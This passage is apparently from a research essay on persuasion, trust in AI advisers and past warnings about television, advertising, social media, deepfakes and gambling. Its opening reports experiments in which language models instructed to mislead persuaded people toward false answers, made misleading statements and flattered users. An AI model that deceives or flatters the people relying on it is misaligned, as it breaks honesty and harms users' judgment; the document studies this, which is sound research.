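Students' own knowledge also helped protect them from false advice. Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 50% sure of their original answer, the adviser was about as persuasive arguing for a false answer as for a true one. When people were 90% sure, it was about 17 percentage points less persuasive if its answer was false. So people seem to check content, as Sperber and colleagues proposed, but they do it poorly on subjects they know little about, which are often the ones they ask a chatbot about.

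Students who saw the correct answers could tell that the unreliable adviser was often wrong, but not why. Someone had told it to mislead them, but they thought this about as likely as honest mistakes. This matters for persuasion knowledge, which depends on recognising that someone is trying to persuade.

In the last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, and the human advisers did so 65% of the time. On the final question, people adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right only half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Of the people who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly identified it as an AI, so their trust can't have come from mistaking it for a person. Reeves and Nass's theory that people treat machines like people doesn't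 explain why they trusted GPT-5 more than the human advisers.

These experiments were harsher than ordinary life in some ways. Few people use a chatbot that is wrong every time, and five short conversations leave little time to learn. But the feedback was much better than most people get. Someone who follows bad career advice may not see the results for years, and even then may not be able to tell whether the advice was to blame.

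### Following users over time

If people gradually learn when to trust AI, they should rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Most studies that follow users measure only how much they trust AI, and people can trust it more without judging it any better.

In *Authorship Drift (2026)*, 302 people wrote with a language model, and their trust in it rose by about 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI (2026)*, trust fell as participants worked through 15 items, but the researchers couldn't reliably estimate whether it also became better calibrated.

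*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content (2026)* reports some evidence of learning. Participants could answer questions by watching a video or by asking an AI, and over three rounds more of them went straight to the AI. When the AI switched from helpful to deceptive answers, the percentage who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. So some people became more careful, but most didn't, even though they could have checked the answers against the video.

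*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck (2026)* reports a study that questioned people in three waves. For one complex problem, confidence in solutions reached with AI rose from 63.6% to 93.8%. The researchers concluded that people's trust was growing faster than their ability to check the answers. They may be right, but part of the increase would be reasonable if the AI tools had improved between waves.

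*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement (2026)* describes two studies of people using AI in their usual activities. Logistics professionals came to trust an AI system even though they recognised its flaws. Chess players who used AI feedback improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with it. Chess is a favourable case because players soon find out who won. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)* notes that, for most everyday uses, researchers still know little about how people adjust their trust after a chatbot makes a mistake. These studies don't establish whether people can become well calibrated over months of ordinary use.

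### How long a lesson stays true

Even people who learn quickly may find their knowledge out of date. Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and the two versions they used are dated a little over five months apart. On matched questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The people in the last experiment were also older and not students, which may account for some of the difference. Anyone who had learned from GPT-4.5 to treat flattery as a warning sign would have found that sign less useful with GPT-5.

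A made-up example shows how slowly one person learns from experience. Suppose one chatbot is right 95% of the time and another 85%, and each user carefully checks one answer a week. After 20 weeks, users of the better chatbot will have found one error on average, and users of the worse one three. But by luck, about 18% of the worse chatbot's users will have found no more than one error, and about 8% of the better one's users at least three. So after nearly five months, many users still couldn't be confident which chatbot they had, and the company might be about to replace it.

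Outdated lessons can make people too suspicious as well as too trusting. If a new model is much more accurate than the old one, people who learned to distrust the old one will waste time checking good answers, or ignore them.

Individuals don't have to do all this learning themselves. A testing organisation can check thousands of answers in the week a model comes out and publish the results, giving users feedback they couldn't collect alone. This is what Laland and Brown call niche construction, and it can keep up with new models when personal experience can't. It works best for questions with agreed answers, such as physics problems. A chatbot's advice on whether someone should leave her husband is hard to mark, though the chatbot may sound just as confident about it as about physics.

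## Earlier predictions about television and advertising

People now say many of the things about AI that critics once said about television and advertising, whose effects researchers have had decades to measure. The comparison is useful only if it includes both the warnings that came true and the ones that now look silly, because it is easy to remember only one kind.

### How to score an old prediction

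Before scoring a prediction, we need to check how its author argued for it. An explicit mismatch prediction infers how people will respond from a difference between the ancestral environment and the present one. A general alarm only warns that a new medium will do harm. Most of the famous warnings about television and advertising are general alarms. They were not based on evolutionary reasoning, so their successes and failures are not evidence for or against it.

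The prediction must also name an outcome that could fail to occur. Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) argued that television was turning public discussion into entertainment. Many readers have found this convincing, but it is hard to think of a measurement that would have proved Postman wrong.

In testing these predictions, what people did is better evidence than how they say they feel. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers is a poor test of television's effects because the two groups differed before they started watching.

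Robert Putnam's general warning about television satisfies these rules better. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist argued that Americans were joining fewer clubs and associations partly because they watched so much television, and researchers can measure both. The economist Benjamin Olken tested a similar claim in Indonesia, where mountains block the signal to some villages but not others. People in villages with better reception spent more time on television and radio and took part in fewer social activities, although village government seemed no worse. In the United States, where television reached some cities years before others, Matthew Gentzkow found that its arrival reduced voter turnout, probably because people gave up newspapers that had carried more political news. But he and Jesse Shapiro found no harm to the later test scores of children who had television before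 starting school, and perhaps a slight benefit.

Some general warnings about television were therefore partly right, but probably for ordinary reasons. People who spend an evening watching television can't spend it at a village meeting, and that would be true whatever environment humans had evolved in.

### Television characters as friends

Satoshi Kanazawa, who explained generosity in anonymous games as a mismatch, thought Putnam had misunderstood what viewers were doing. In *Bowling with our imaginary friends* (2002), he argued that people unconsciously fail to distinguish television characters from real friends. He reasoned that in the ancestral environment, a lifelike image of someone you saw repeatedly was always that person in the flesh, usually a friend or relative, and anyone you knew also knew you. Minds that evolved there would have no separate category for familiar people who don't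 know you. He supported this with an analogy to pornography, which arouses men even though they cannot have sex with a photograph.

He predicted that people who watch more television would feel as if they had more friends. He also predicted that programmes about families would satisfy women and programmes about people at work would satisfy men, because American women's close friends include more relatives than men's do, and men's include more colleagues.

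This is an explicit mismatch prediction that could have failed. The predicted outcome is contentment, whereas Putnam's alarm implied that heavy viewers would be less satisfied with their friendships. Reasoning from mismatch therefore does not always lead to a prediction of harm.

Kanazawa tested the idea with the General Social Survey, an interview survey of representative samples of American adults conducted since 1972. In 1993, respondents rated their satisfaction with their friendships from 1 to 7 and reported how often they watched various kinds of programme, on a five-step scale from never to every day. Kanazawa counted dramas and situation comedies as programmes about families, and news and the programmes of PBS, the American public broadcaster, as more about people at work. The table shows how much satisfaction changed with each step up in viewing frequency, after adjustment for age,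 race, education, marital status and total hours of television.

| Programmes | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dramas and situation comedies | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| News | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| PBS | −0.04 | +0.16 |

The figures for women watching dramas and comedies and for men watching PBS were statistically significant, and the one for men watching news narrowly missed. The effects are small. A woman who watched dramas and comedies every day would be about a third of a point more satisfied than one who never did. But having more friends also makes little difference. In the survey's 1986 round, each additional friend was associated with about 0.02 points more satisfaction among women, so one step up in viewing frequency was associated with about as much added satisfaction as four more friends. Kanazawa concluded that television is how people now take part in groups, because "we do not really know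 that we are not participating in them".

His own table contains a result that he does not discuss. Among men, each extra hour of television a day went with 0.11 to 0.13 points *less* satisfaction with friendships, and among women hours made no clear difference. The broad prediction, that people who watch more should feel they have more friends, therefore found no support, and the men look more like Putnam's viewers than Kanazawa's. (The figure compares men who watched a given kind of programme equally often, so it isn't a clean test of total viewing.)

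The evidence for a difference between the sexes is also weaker than it looks. An effect can be significant in women and not in men even when the difference between them is not significant. In Kanazawa's published figures, PBS is the only case where the gap between men and women is clearly larger than chance would explain. It is also questionable to count situation comedies as family programmes in 1993, when *Cheers* was set in a bar and *Murphy Brown* in a newsroom. Finally, the survey data were about eight years old when he wrote the paper, so the details of the prediction could have been fitted to the answers.

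### Freese's reanalysis

The sociologist Jeremy Freese replied in 2003 in *Imaginary Imaginary Friends?*. He argued that people who are satisfied with one part of their lives tend to be satisfied with the others, so a cheerful person who likes comedies will report high satisfaction with friendships even without mistaking people on television for friends. Freese therefore looked at satisfaction with friendships relative to satisfaction with life in general, and found that television had no effect on it.

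Kanazawa (2003), in *The relativity of relative satisfaction*, answered that the survey contained a better measure of general satisfaction, a single question asking whether people were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. After he adjusted for the answers, the result for women and comedies held, the one for men and PBS got stronger, and the one for men and news weakened (p = 0.12). He conceded that whether television affects relative satisfaction depends on the measure.

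A question with only three possible answers probably misses much of people's general cheerfulness, and the part it misses could still produce Kanazawa's result. Freese's adjustment seems the more thorough of the two. Even so, Freese has since written, on a web page listing his publications, that he has come to believe "the idea had more merit to it all along".

It would be unfair to judge evolutionary psychology by this one study. Crooked Timber's *The Blank #Slatepitch* (2011) quotes researchers in the field who had reviewed Kanazawa's papers. They complained that journals had printed some of the papers almost unaltered after reviewers at other journals had rejected them on scientific grounds.

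### Attachment without confusion

Even if the original result had survived every reanalysis, it would not have shown that anyone confused characters with friends. The survey asked how satisfied people were, and people can be satisfied for many reasons. The pattern has several other possible explanations, though Kanazawa wrote that he could think of none. People with good friendships may watch comedies together or enjoy talking about them the next day. A familiar cast may also be comforting in its own right, as familiar music is.

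A better test would look for effects that only confusing characters with friends would produce. If viewers' minds count characters as friends, heavy viewers should report having more friends than light viewers do, and should make less effort to see their real friends.

People do become attached to media figures, and psychologists have studied this one-sided attachment since 1956, when Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named it "parasocial" interaction. University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) describes research by Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg in which 701 students reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while they watched. The students presumably knew that no one was with them, since they could report that they watched because they were lonely. Young children also generally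 know that they made up their imaginary companions, and still enjoy their company.

Kanazawa's claim was about unconscious responses, so a defender could say that what people know doesn't matter. An experiment by Wendi Gardner and Megan Knowles, published in 2008, gives this defence some support. People usually do easy tasks better and hard tasks worse when somebody is watching them. Gardner and Knowles found the same pattern in people working near a picture of their favourite television character, compared with people near a picture of a character they didn't care about. This is much closer to what Kanazawa had in mind than a satisfaction survey is, and it resembles what Reeves and Nass claimed about computers. But Kanazawa's theory should apply to any face that viewers see often, and the effect appeared only with characters people were fond of.

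Later work therefore supports, at most, the claim that a character people love can set off some of the responses they have to a real person. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that people can't tell the two apart.

### The fear of hidden persuasion

The best-known warning about advertising, *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) by the journalist Vance Packard, did not rely on evolutionary arguments. Packard described "motivation researchers" who borrowed methods from psychoanalysis to find desires that shoppers would not admit to or did not know they had. One had advised a car company that men saw a convertible as a kind of mistress, and that it would draw them into the showroom, where they would buy a sedan. Packard thought such methods threatened people's freedom to make up their own minds, but much of his evidence that the methods worked came from the people selling them.

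Later that year, a market researcher called James Vicary said he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a New Jersey cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, and that over six weeks popcorn sales had risen 58% and Coca-Cola sales 18%. His claim caused an outcry, and American broadcasters soon barred subliminal messages, meaning ones too faint or too brief to perceive consciously. Vicary never published his data, and in 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to mean anything.

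Vicary at least specified an outcome, so others could test his claim. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "telephone now" 352 times during a programme, after telling viewers it would contain a hidden message. Calls did not increase. Hundreds of people wrote in to guess the message, and many reported feeling hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard Vicary's claim about popcorn.

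Controlled experiments gave similar results. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (1991) tested commercial tapes with subliminal messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on half of them. After about a month, the messages had made no difference, but more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in whichever one was on the label.

Subliminal messages can have some effect under narrow conditions. Johan Karremans and colleagues (2006) flashed the name of an iced tea at students and then offered them a choice of drinks. The message made students choose the tea more often only if they were already thirsty. Even this result may overstate the effect, because many experiments with brief prompts have failed to replicate.

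The fear of subliminal advertising closely resembles the argument that minds contain hidden flaws an AI could exploit. Researchers found that subliminal messages at most nudged people towards something they already wanted. But nobody in the 1950s could try millions of variations on millions of people, so the failure of one crude technique doesn't rule out better ones. The episode does show how readily the public and the press accepted a report of mind control with no data behind it.

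### What ordinary advertising does to sales

Most advertising is in plain view, and until recently economists probably overestimated its effects too. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks.

Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so sales and advertising rise together even if the advertising does nothing. To get around this, Shapiro and colleagues relied on how companies buy airtime. Companies buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and the rest depends on which slots are free or cheap, so the exact week in which a given city sees more of an advertisement is partly accidental. The researchers compared sales in weeks with more and less advertising, after removing the effects of season, store and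 national trends. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising.

The researchers expressed the results as elasticities, the percentage by which sales change when advertising changes by 1%. The average was 0.023 and the median 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. For two-thirds of the brands, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had put the average above 0.15. The closest older estimate, 0.05 for established products, came from experiments in the 1980s that randomly assigned households to see different advertising.

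At these rates, more than 80% of the brands were losing money on the last dollar they spent on advertising, and only a third were better off than if they hadn't advertised at all. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear for their careers if someone shows the advertising to be unprofitable, or may have believed inflated estimates, since journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. The companies seem to have overestimated the effect of advertising, as did the critics who feared it.

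The method measures only effects that last up to a year, and it covers mostly familiar brands. It would miss any influence that seventy years of commercials have had on what people consider a normal breakfast.

### Political advertising

Worries about political persuasion are easier to test, because elections produce a definite outcome and campaigns are often willing to run experiments. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate was that letters, phone calls and visits have zero effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election. For contact in the last two months, the average effect in the earlier experiments was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, and the highest estimate those experiments supported was one in 175. Kalla and Broockman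 thought television and online advertising probably had zero effect as well, though they had fewer experiments on these.

Campaigns did persuade people in some circumstances. Contact many months before a general election often had an effect at first, but it had worn off in the studies that checked again later. Contact moved the result by about 3 points in votes on ballot measures, where people decide a policy question directly. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels, which ballot measures lack. A voter who knows nothing else about a candidate still knows the party, and for most people that decides their vote. The employers on Freelancer.com likewise had reputation scores to go by. People seem harder to sway when they have another cue, and many of the questions they take to a chatbot come with nothing like a party label.

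A small average effect could still hide large effects on some people. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) looked for such people and found little evidence of them. It reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which 34,000 Americans saw either one or more of 49 real campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement. On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the most contested states.

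The researchers' later *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that the largest single result in the right direction was a shift of 0.43 points. If they had run only that experiment, they might well have published a paper claiming that a certain kind of advertisement was remarkably powerful.

Other evidence leaves more room for persuasion. A summary of Kalla and Broockman's work describes a campaign group that ran experiments early in the season to see who responded, then focused on similar people. In one state, this gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls and intuition. Coppock and colleagues compared broad groups such as parties, so they could easily have missed smaller groups of responsive voters. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022) that television advertising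 matters much more in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. This fits the idea that people are easier to persuade when they know less. An effect of 0.7 points, if it is real and lasts until the vote, is enough to decide a close election.

People grew alarmed again when social media let campaigns aim advertisements at chosen individuals. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, wrote of "significant risks to politics" when he announced that the platform would not run political advertisements in 2020. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such advertisements on tens of thousands of users of each platform. They removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarised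 they were, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted.

But the campaigns had not been trying very hard to change minds. Allcott and colleagues found that people saw mainly advertisements from the party they already supported, and that nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for money. The experiment is good evidence about the advertising that campaigns bought in the last weeks of a bitterly divided election, but weaker evidence about what someone could achieve by talking to undecided voters at length, as a chatbot can.

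### Small averages and serious harm

None of these averages proves that advertising is harmless. Suppose an advertisement gets one teenager in 100 to start smoking and has no effect on the other 99. The average effect is one percentage point. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in an experiment with 2,000 teenagers in each group. But if four million teenagers saw the advertisement, 40,000 of them would start smoking because of it.

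Tobacco is probably the strongest case of harm from advertising. Chris Lovato and colleagues reviewed studies that followed teenagers over time and found that non-smokers who were more aware of tobacco advertising, or liked it more, were more likely to take up smoking later. Teenagers who are already curious about cigarettes may also pay more attention to the advertisements, so we can't conclude from these studies alone that advertising causes smoking. But Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that smoking fell where governments banned nearly all tobacco advertising. Partial bans had little effect, presumably because companies moved their spending to the kinds of advertising that were still legal.

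A cigarette advertisement can do great harm without being very persuasive. It only has to get someone to try a few cigarettes, and the nicotine can then addict them. Shampoo isn't addictive, so a weak shampoo advertisement just sells a little more shampoo. The harm a weak advertisement does therefore depends on what it persuades people to try, which measurements of persuasion alone don't capture.

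Experiments have tested whether food advertising makes people eat more. Jennifer Harris and colleagues (2009) gave children aged 7 to 11 a bowl of crackers while they watched a cartoon. Children who saw food advertisements during the cartoon ate 45% more than those who saw other advertisements, although none of the advertisements was for the crackers. Emma Boyland and colleagues (2016) pooled experiments of this kind and found that food advertising made children eat more but had no clear effect on adults.

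Adults and young children share the evolved preferences for sweet and fatty foods, which are among the best established in humans, so those preferences alone don't explain why the advertisements affected the two groups differently. Adults have persuasion knowledge, which young children lack, and more practice at resisting snacks. A regulator who relied on the adult results would have concluded that the advertisements were harmless.

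## Earlier predictions about the internet and social media

Researchers have had less time to check warnings about the internet than the older warnings about television. Four of the internet warnings are specific enough to judge by the same rules: that going online makes people lonely, that social media harms adolescents' mental health, that fabricated videos and recordings would deceive voters in 2024, and that online gambling would ruin some people who took it up.

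### Loneliness on the early internet

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection. Robert Kraut and colleagues reported the first results in *Internet paradox* (1998). Among 169 people in 73 of the households, those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The finding reached the front page of the *New York Times*, according to a reference book from ABC-CLIO.

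The effects were small, and the researchers explained them without referring to evolution. In an interview published by the Markle Foundation, Kraut said the problem seemed to be what people gave up to go online. Chatting with strangers was more convenient than dinner with friends but less valuable, so "the easy is driving out the good". He also doubted that the results would be the same in a different era.

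He was right to doubt it. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes a follow-up of 208 members of the same families. In the later period, people who used the internet more became less depressed, and their use no longer predicted loneliness. The only earlier harm that remained was an increase in stress. The final paper, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, appeared in 2002.

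The researchers could not tell whether the people had changed or the internet had, because by 1998 the families had more experience and more of their friends were online. Kraut favoured the idea that the internet had changed, telling Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001) that it was "a better place to be and live than it was in 1995". In 1998, someone could have made a convincing mismatch argument that people evolved to keep their friends by meeting them face to face, but that argument would also have given people reason to expect the harm to last.

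The team then tried to run an experiment by offering free internet service to a random half of a group of households that had just bought a computer. Within six months, 94% of the households with the offer had internet access, but 84% of the others had got it on their own, so the two groups were too similar to compare usefully. The researchers instead followed heavier and lighter users, along with some people who had bought televisions. This time heavier users tended to gain friends and spend more time with people in person. But extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier.

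The prediction about the average user therefore failed within about three years. This study provides some evidence, though only correlational, for the narrower claim that the internet is bad for people who find socializing difficult.

### Haidt's case about adolescents

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that adolescents in many rich countries moved much of their social life onto smartphones between about 2010 and 2015, and that this helped cause the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed, especially among girls. He attributes the harm to less time with friends, less sleep, fragmented attention and addiction.

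Part of Haidt's book is an explicit mismatch argument. He says that human childhood is long because children need years of play and of learning from others, and that children evolved to copy both what most people do and what prestigious people do. Social media gives them thousands of people to copy and shows how many others approve of each. Yong and colleagues make the related prediction that constant exposure to inflated signs of status makes people feel they face more competition, which leads some to chase status obsessively and others to become hostile or withdraw.

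Most of Haidt's evidence does not depend on this evolutionary reasoning. If phones keep teenagers awake, the lost sleep will harm them regardless of what their ancestors copied. To test the evolutionary part, researchers would have to change the signs of status and leave the rest of the platform alone. Instagram came close when it hid the number of likes from some users. In 2021 its head, Adam Mosseri, said this had changed people's experience less than the company expected. However, the company had an interest in saying so, and a feed without like counts still shows other signs of status, such as beauty and wealth.

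Haidt's critics mostly dispute the size and direction of the effect. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The result became famous for the comparison that eating potatoes had nearly as strong an association. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, or 2–4% of the variation. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that adolescents who already have problems may use social media more.

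The share of variation explained is a poor guide to harm. Suppose a quarter of teenagers use social media heavily and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the rest. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, but heavy use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. Critics who cite the small percentage and parents who worry about the doubled risk could be looking at the same data. (Neither number shows that social media is the cause.)

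Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, now separate two questions. The first is whether social media is reasonably safe for children. They say it is not, citing surveys, company documents, correlations, experiments and natural experiments. The second, as they put it in the World Happiness Report (2026), is whether the spread of social media was a major cause of the decline in adolescents' mental health. The answers could differ. If a stranger blackmails a boy with intimate photographs he sent through an app, the app has exposed him to serious harm, even if something else explains most of the national trend.

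Tristan Harris, who brought Wilson's sentence into debates about technology, says in *The Narrow Path* (2025) that his 2017 warning about social media has come true. His evidence is that young people are the most anxious and depressed generation in living memory. That shows that the outcome occurred, but not that social media caused it.

### What happens when people quit

Experiments can get around the problem that troubled people use social media more. By far the largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), involved about 35,000 American adults. The researchers paid a random 27% of them to stay off either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and paid the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy,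 depressed or anxious.

People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on emotional state, and those who left Instagram for longer scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. With an effect of 0.060, the average person who quit Facebook would feel better than about 52% of those who hadn't, rather than the 50% expected if quitting had no effect. For comparison, psychological treatments improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. A different measure of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

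Smaller experiments usually find larger effects. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found that cutting back improved well-being by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). Burnell and colleagues called this "only weak support" for such restrictions. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) found an effect of 0.25 on depression across ten trials. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, pooled 35 studies and found effects of 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being.

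Not all reviews agree. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant effect across ten studies in which people gave up social media entirely. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and could not distinguish the effect from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed his data, accounting for how long people had stayed off, and concluded that there were benefits. *Digital bridges to social connection* combined five studies and found a reduction in loneliness of 0.24, but the confidence interval just included zero.

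The small trials may exaggerate the benefit, because journals are more likely to publish positive results and because people who sign up for a digital detox know it is supposed to help. The large trial may understate the benefit, because its control group also quit for a week and because participants spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps, which may have included other social media such as TikTok.

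These experiments are also limited because they test individuals, not groups. Haidt argues that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so the benefit might be larger if they all quit together. A study of Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 comes closer to testing this, since Facebook changed the social life of a whole college at once. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. But Facebook then had no news feed, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so the result may not apply to today's platforms.

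The other limit is age. According to ScienceBlog, a 2026 review covered 40 randomised experiments, none of which included anyone under 16. In the large trial, leaving Instagram seemed to benefit mainly women aged 18 to 24, which might suggest that girls would benefit too. However, leaving Facebook seemed to benefit people over 35, and the researchers had not planned either comparison in advance. The evidence supports a small average benefit for adults who cut back, but it doesn't settle whether younger adolescents would benefit more or whether social media caused much of the decline in their mental health.

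### Australia's age limit

Governments have begun to act before the question is settled. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have since moved towards similar laws.

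So far the Australian law has changed children's habits too little to be a good test of Haidt's theory. In July 2026 the online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), reported that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Stanford Social Media Lab's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* adds that half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had never asked them to prove their age. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more parents were unaware that their child used social media.

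A separate study of 408 adolescents, summarised by BMJ Group, found that daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds. Over the same period, it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. If daily use would otherwise have risen among the younger group too, the law had more effect than the fall alone suggests. But the sample was small and came mostly from one state.

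In surveys for the Family Online Safety Institute (2026), most parents and children said the ban had been good for children's mental health, although about half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts. Parents who supported the ban may well see improvements even if there are none. The regulator, eSafety, will follow families for two years as part of its evaluation and says it is too early to judge the results. Even a clear improvement would not show that evolved instincts about status had caused the earlier problems, because the law changes how children sleep and spend their time as well as what they see.

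### The deepfake election

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. It warned that AI would make convincing falsehoods easier to produce. The warning was general, but it is easy to turn into a mismatch argument, because until recently, if you saw and heard someone you knew say something, they had said it.

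That cue has become unreliable. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined results from 56 papers and found that people could tell deepfakes from genuine material only about 56% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing. If an unreliable cue were enough to cause widespread deception, many voters should have been deceived in the elections.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-generated falsehoods or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that such material had measurably changed a result. The News Literacy Project catalogued nearly 1,000 false claims about the American election and found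 that about 6% involved generative AI.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, as when a campaign used AI to translate a candidate's speech. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger had already found that nearly half of Americans shown a fabricated video of a political scandal believed it, but that text or audio convinced people about as often.

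Hugo Mercier had predicted much of this. In October 2023 he, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown, partly because few people look for falsehoods. Earlier evidence supported their argument. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of a large sample of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election.

Counts of viral fakes miss those that nobody recognised and those that people sent privately, and they can't rule out that some votes changed. But the forecast was that fakes would cause serious disruption, and nobody has found it. Romania did annul a presidential election in December 2024, but the main concern was a coordinated TikTok campaign to promote one candidate, not fabricated video. Harris's 2025 warning that "floods of deepfakes" would overwhelm the information environment is harder to judge, because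 he gave neither a number nor a date.

Deepfakes have since done more obvious harm outside elections. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child protection organisation, about one in 17 said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude. Such an image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

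Knowing that a video is fake may not remove its influence either. In experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, many people who were warned that a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing was a deepfake still relied on it. The forecast about 2024 looks wrong on the available evidence. That is only weak evidence about later elections, because the tools have improved and campaigns have had time to learn how to use them.

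### Online gambling

In 1999 a commission set up by the US Congress warned that the speed and privacy of internet gambling could make gambling problems worse, and recommended banning most internet gambling. The commission identified a mechanism and an outcome without mentioning evolution.

In 2009 the psychologist Andreas Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett offered an evolutionary explanation. Wild foods tend to grow in clumps, so a forager who has just found some berries should expect more nearby. They found that both American students and the Shuar, who hunt and garden in Ecuador, expected streaks even in random sequences of coin tosses. A slot machine pays out at random, so the same expectation could keep a gambler playing after a win. This is a fairly good mismatch hypothesis, but it describes a tendency that almost everyone has, and most people who gamble don't ruin themselves.

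The evidence of harm is strong, though some of the most striking figures come from correlations. A review published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2024 estimated that 15.8% of adults who play online casino games or slots may have a gambling disorder. People with gambling problems try many forms of gambling, so some of these players would have had a disorder without online gambling. In 2014 Kahlil Philander and Terri-Lynn MacKay tried to correct for this and found no sign that online gambling made problems worse.

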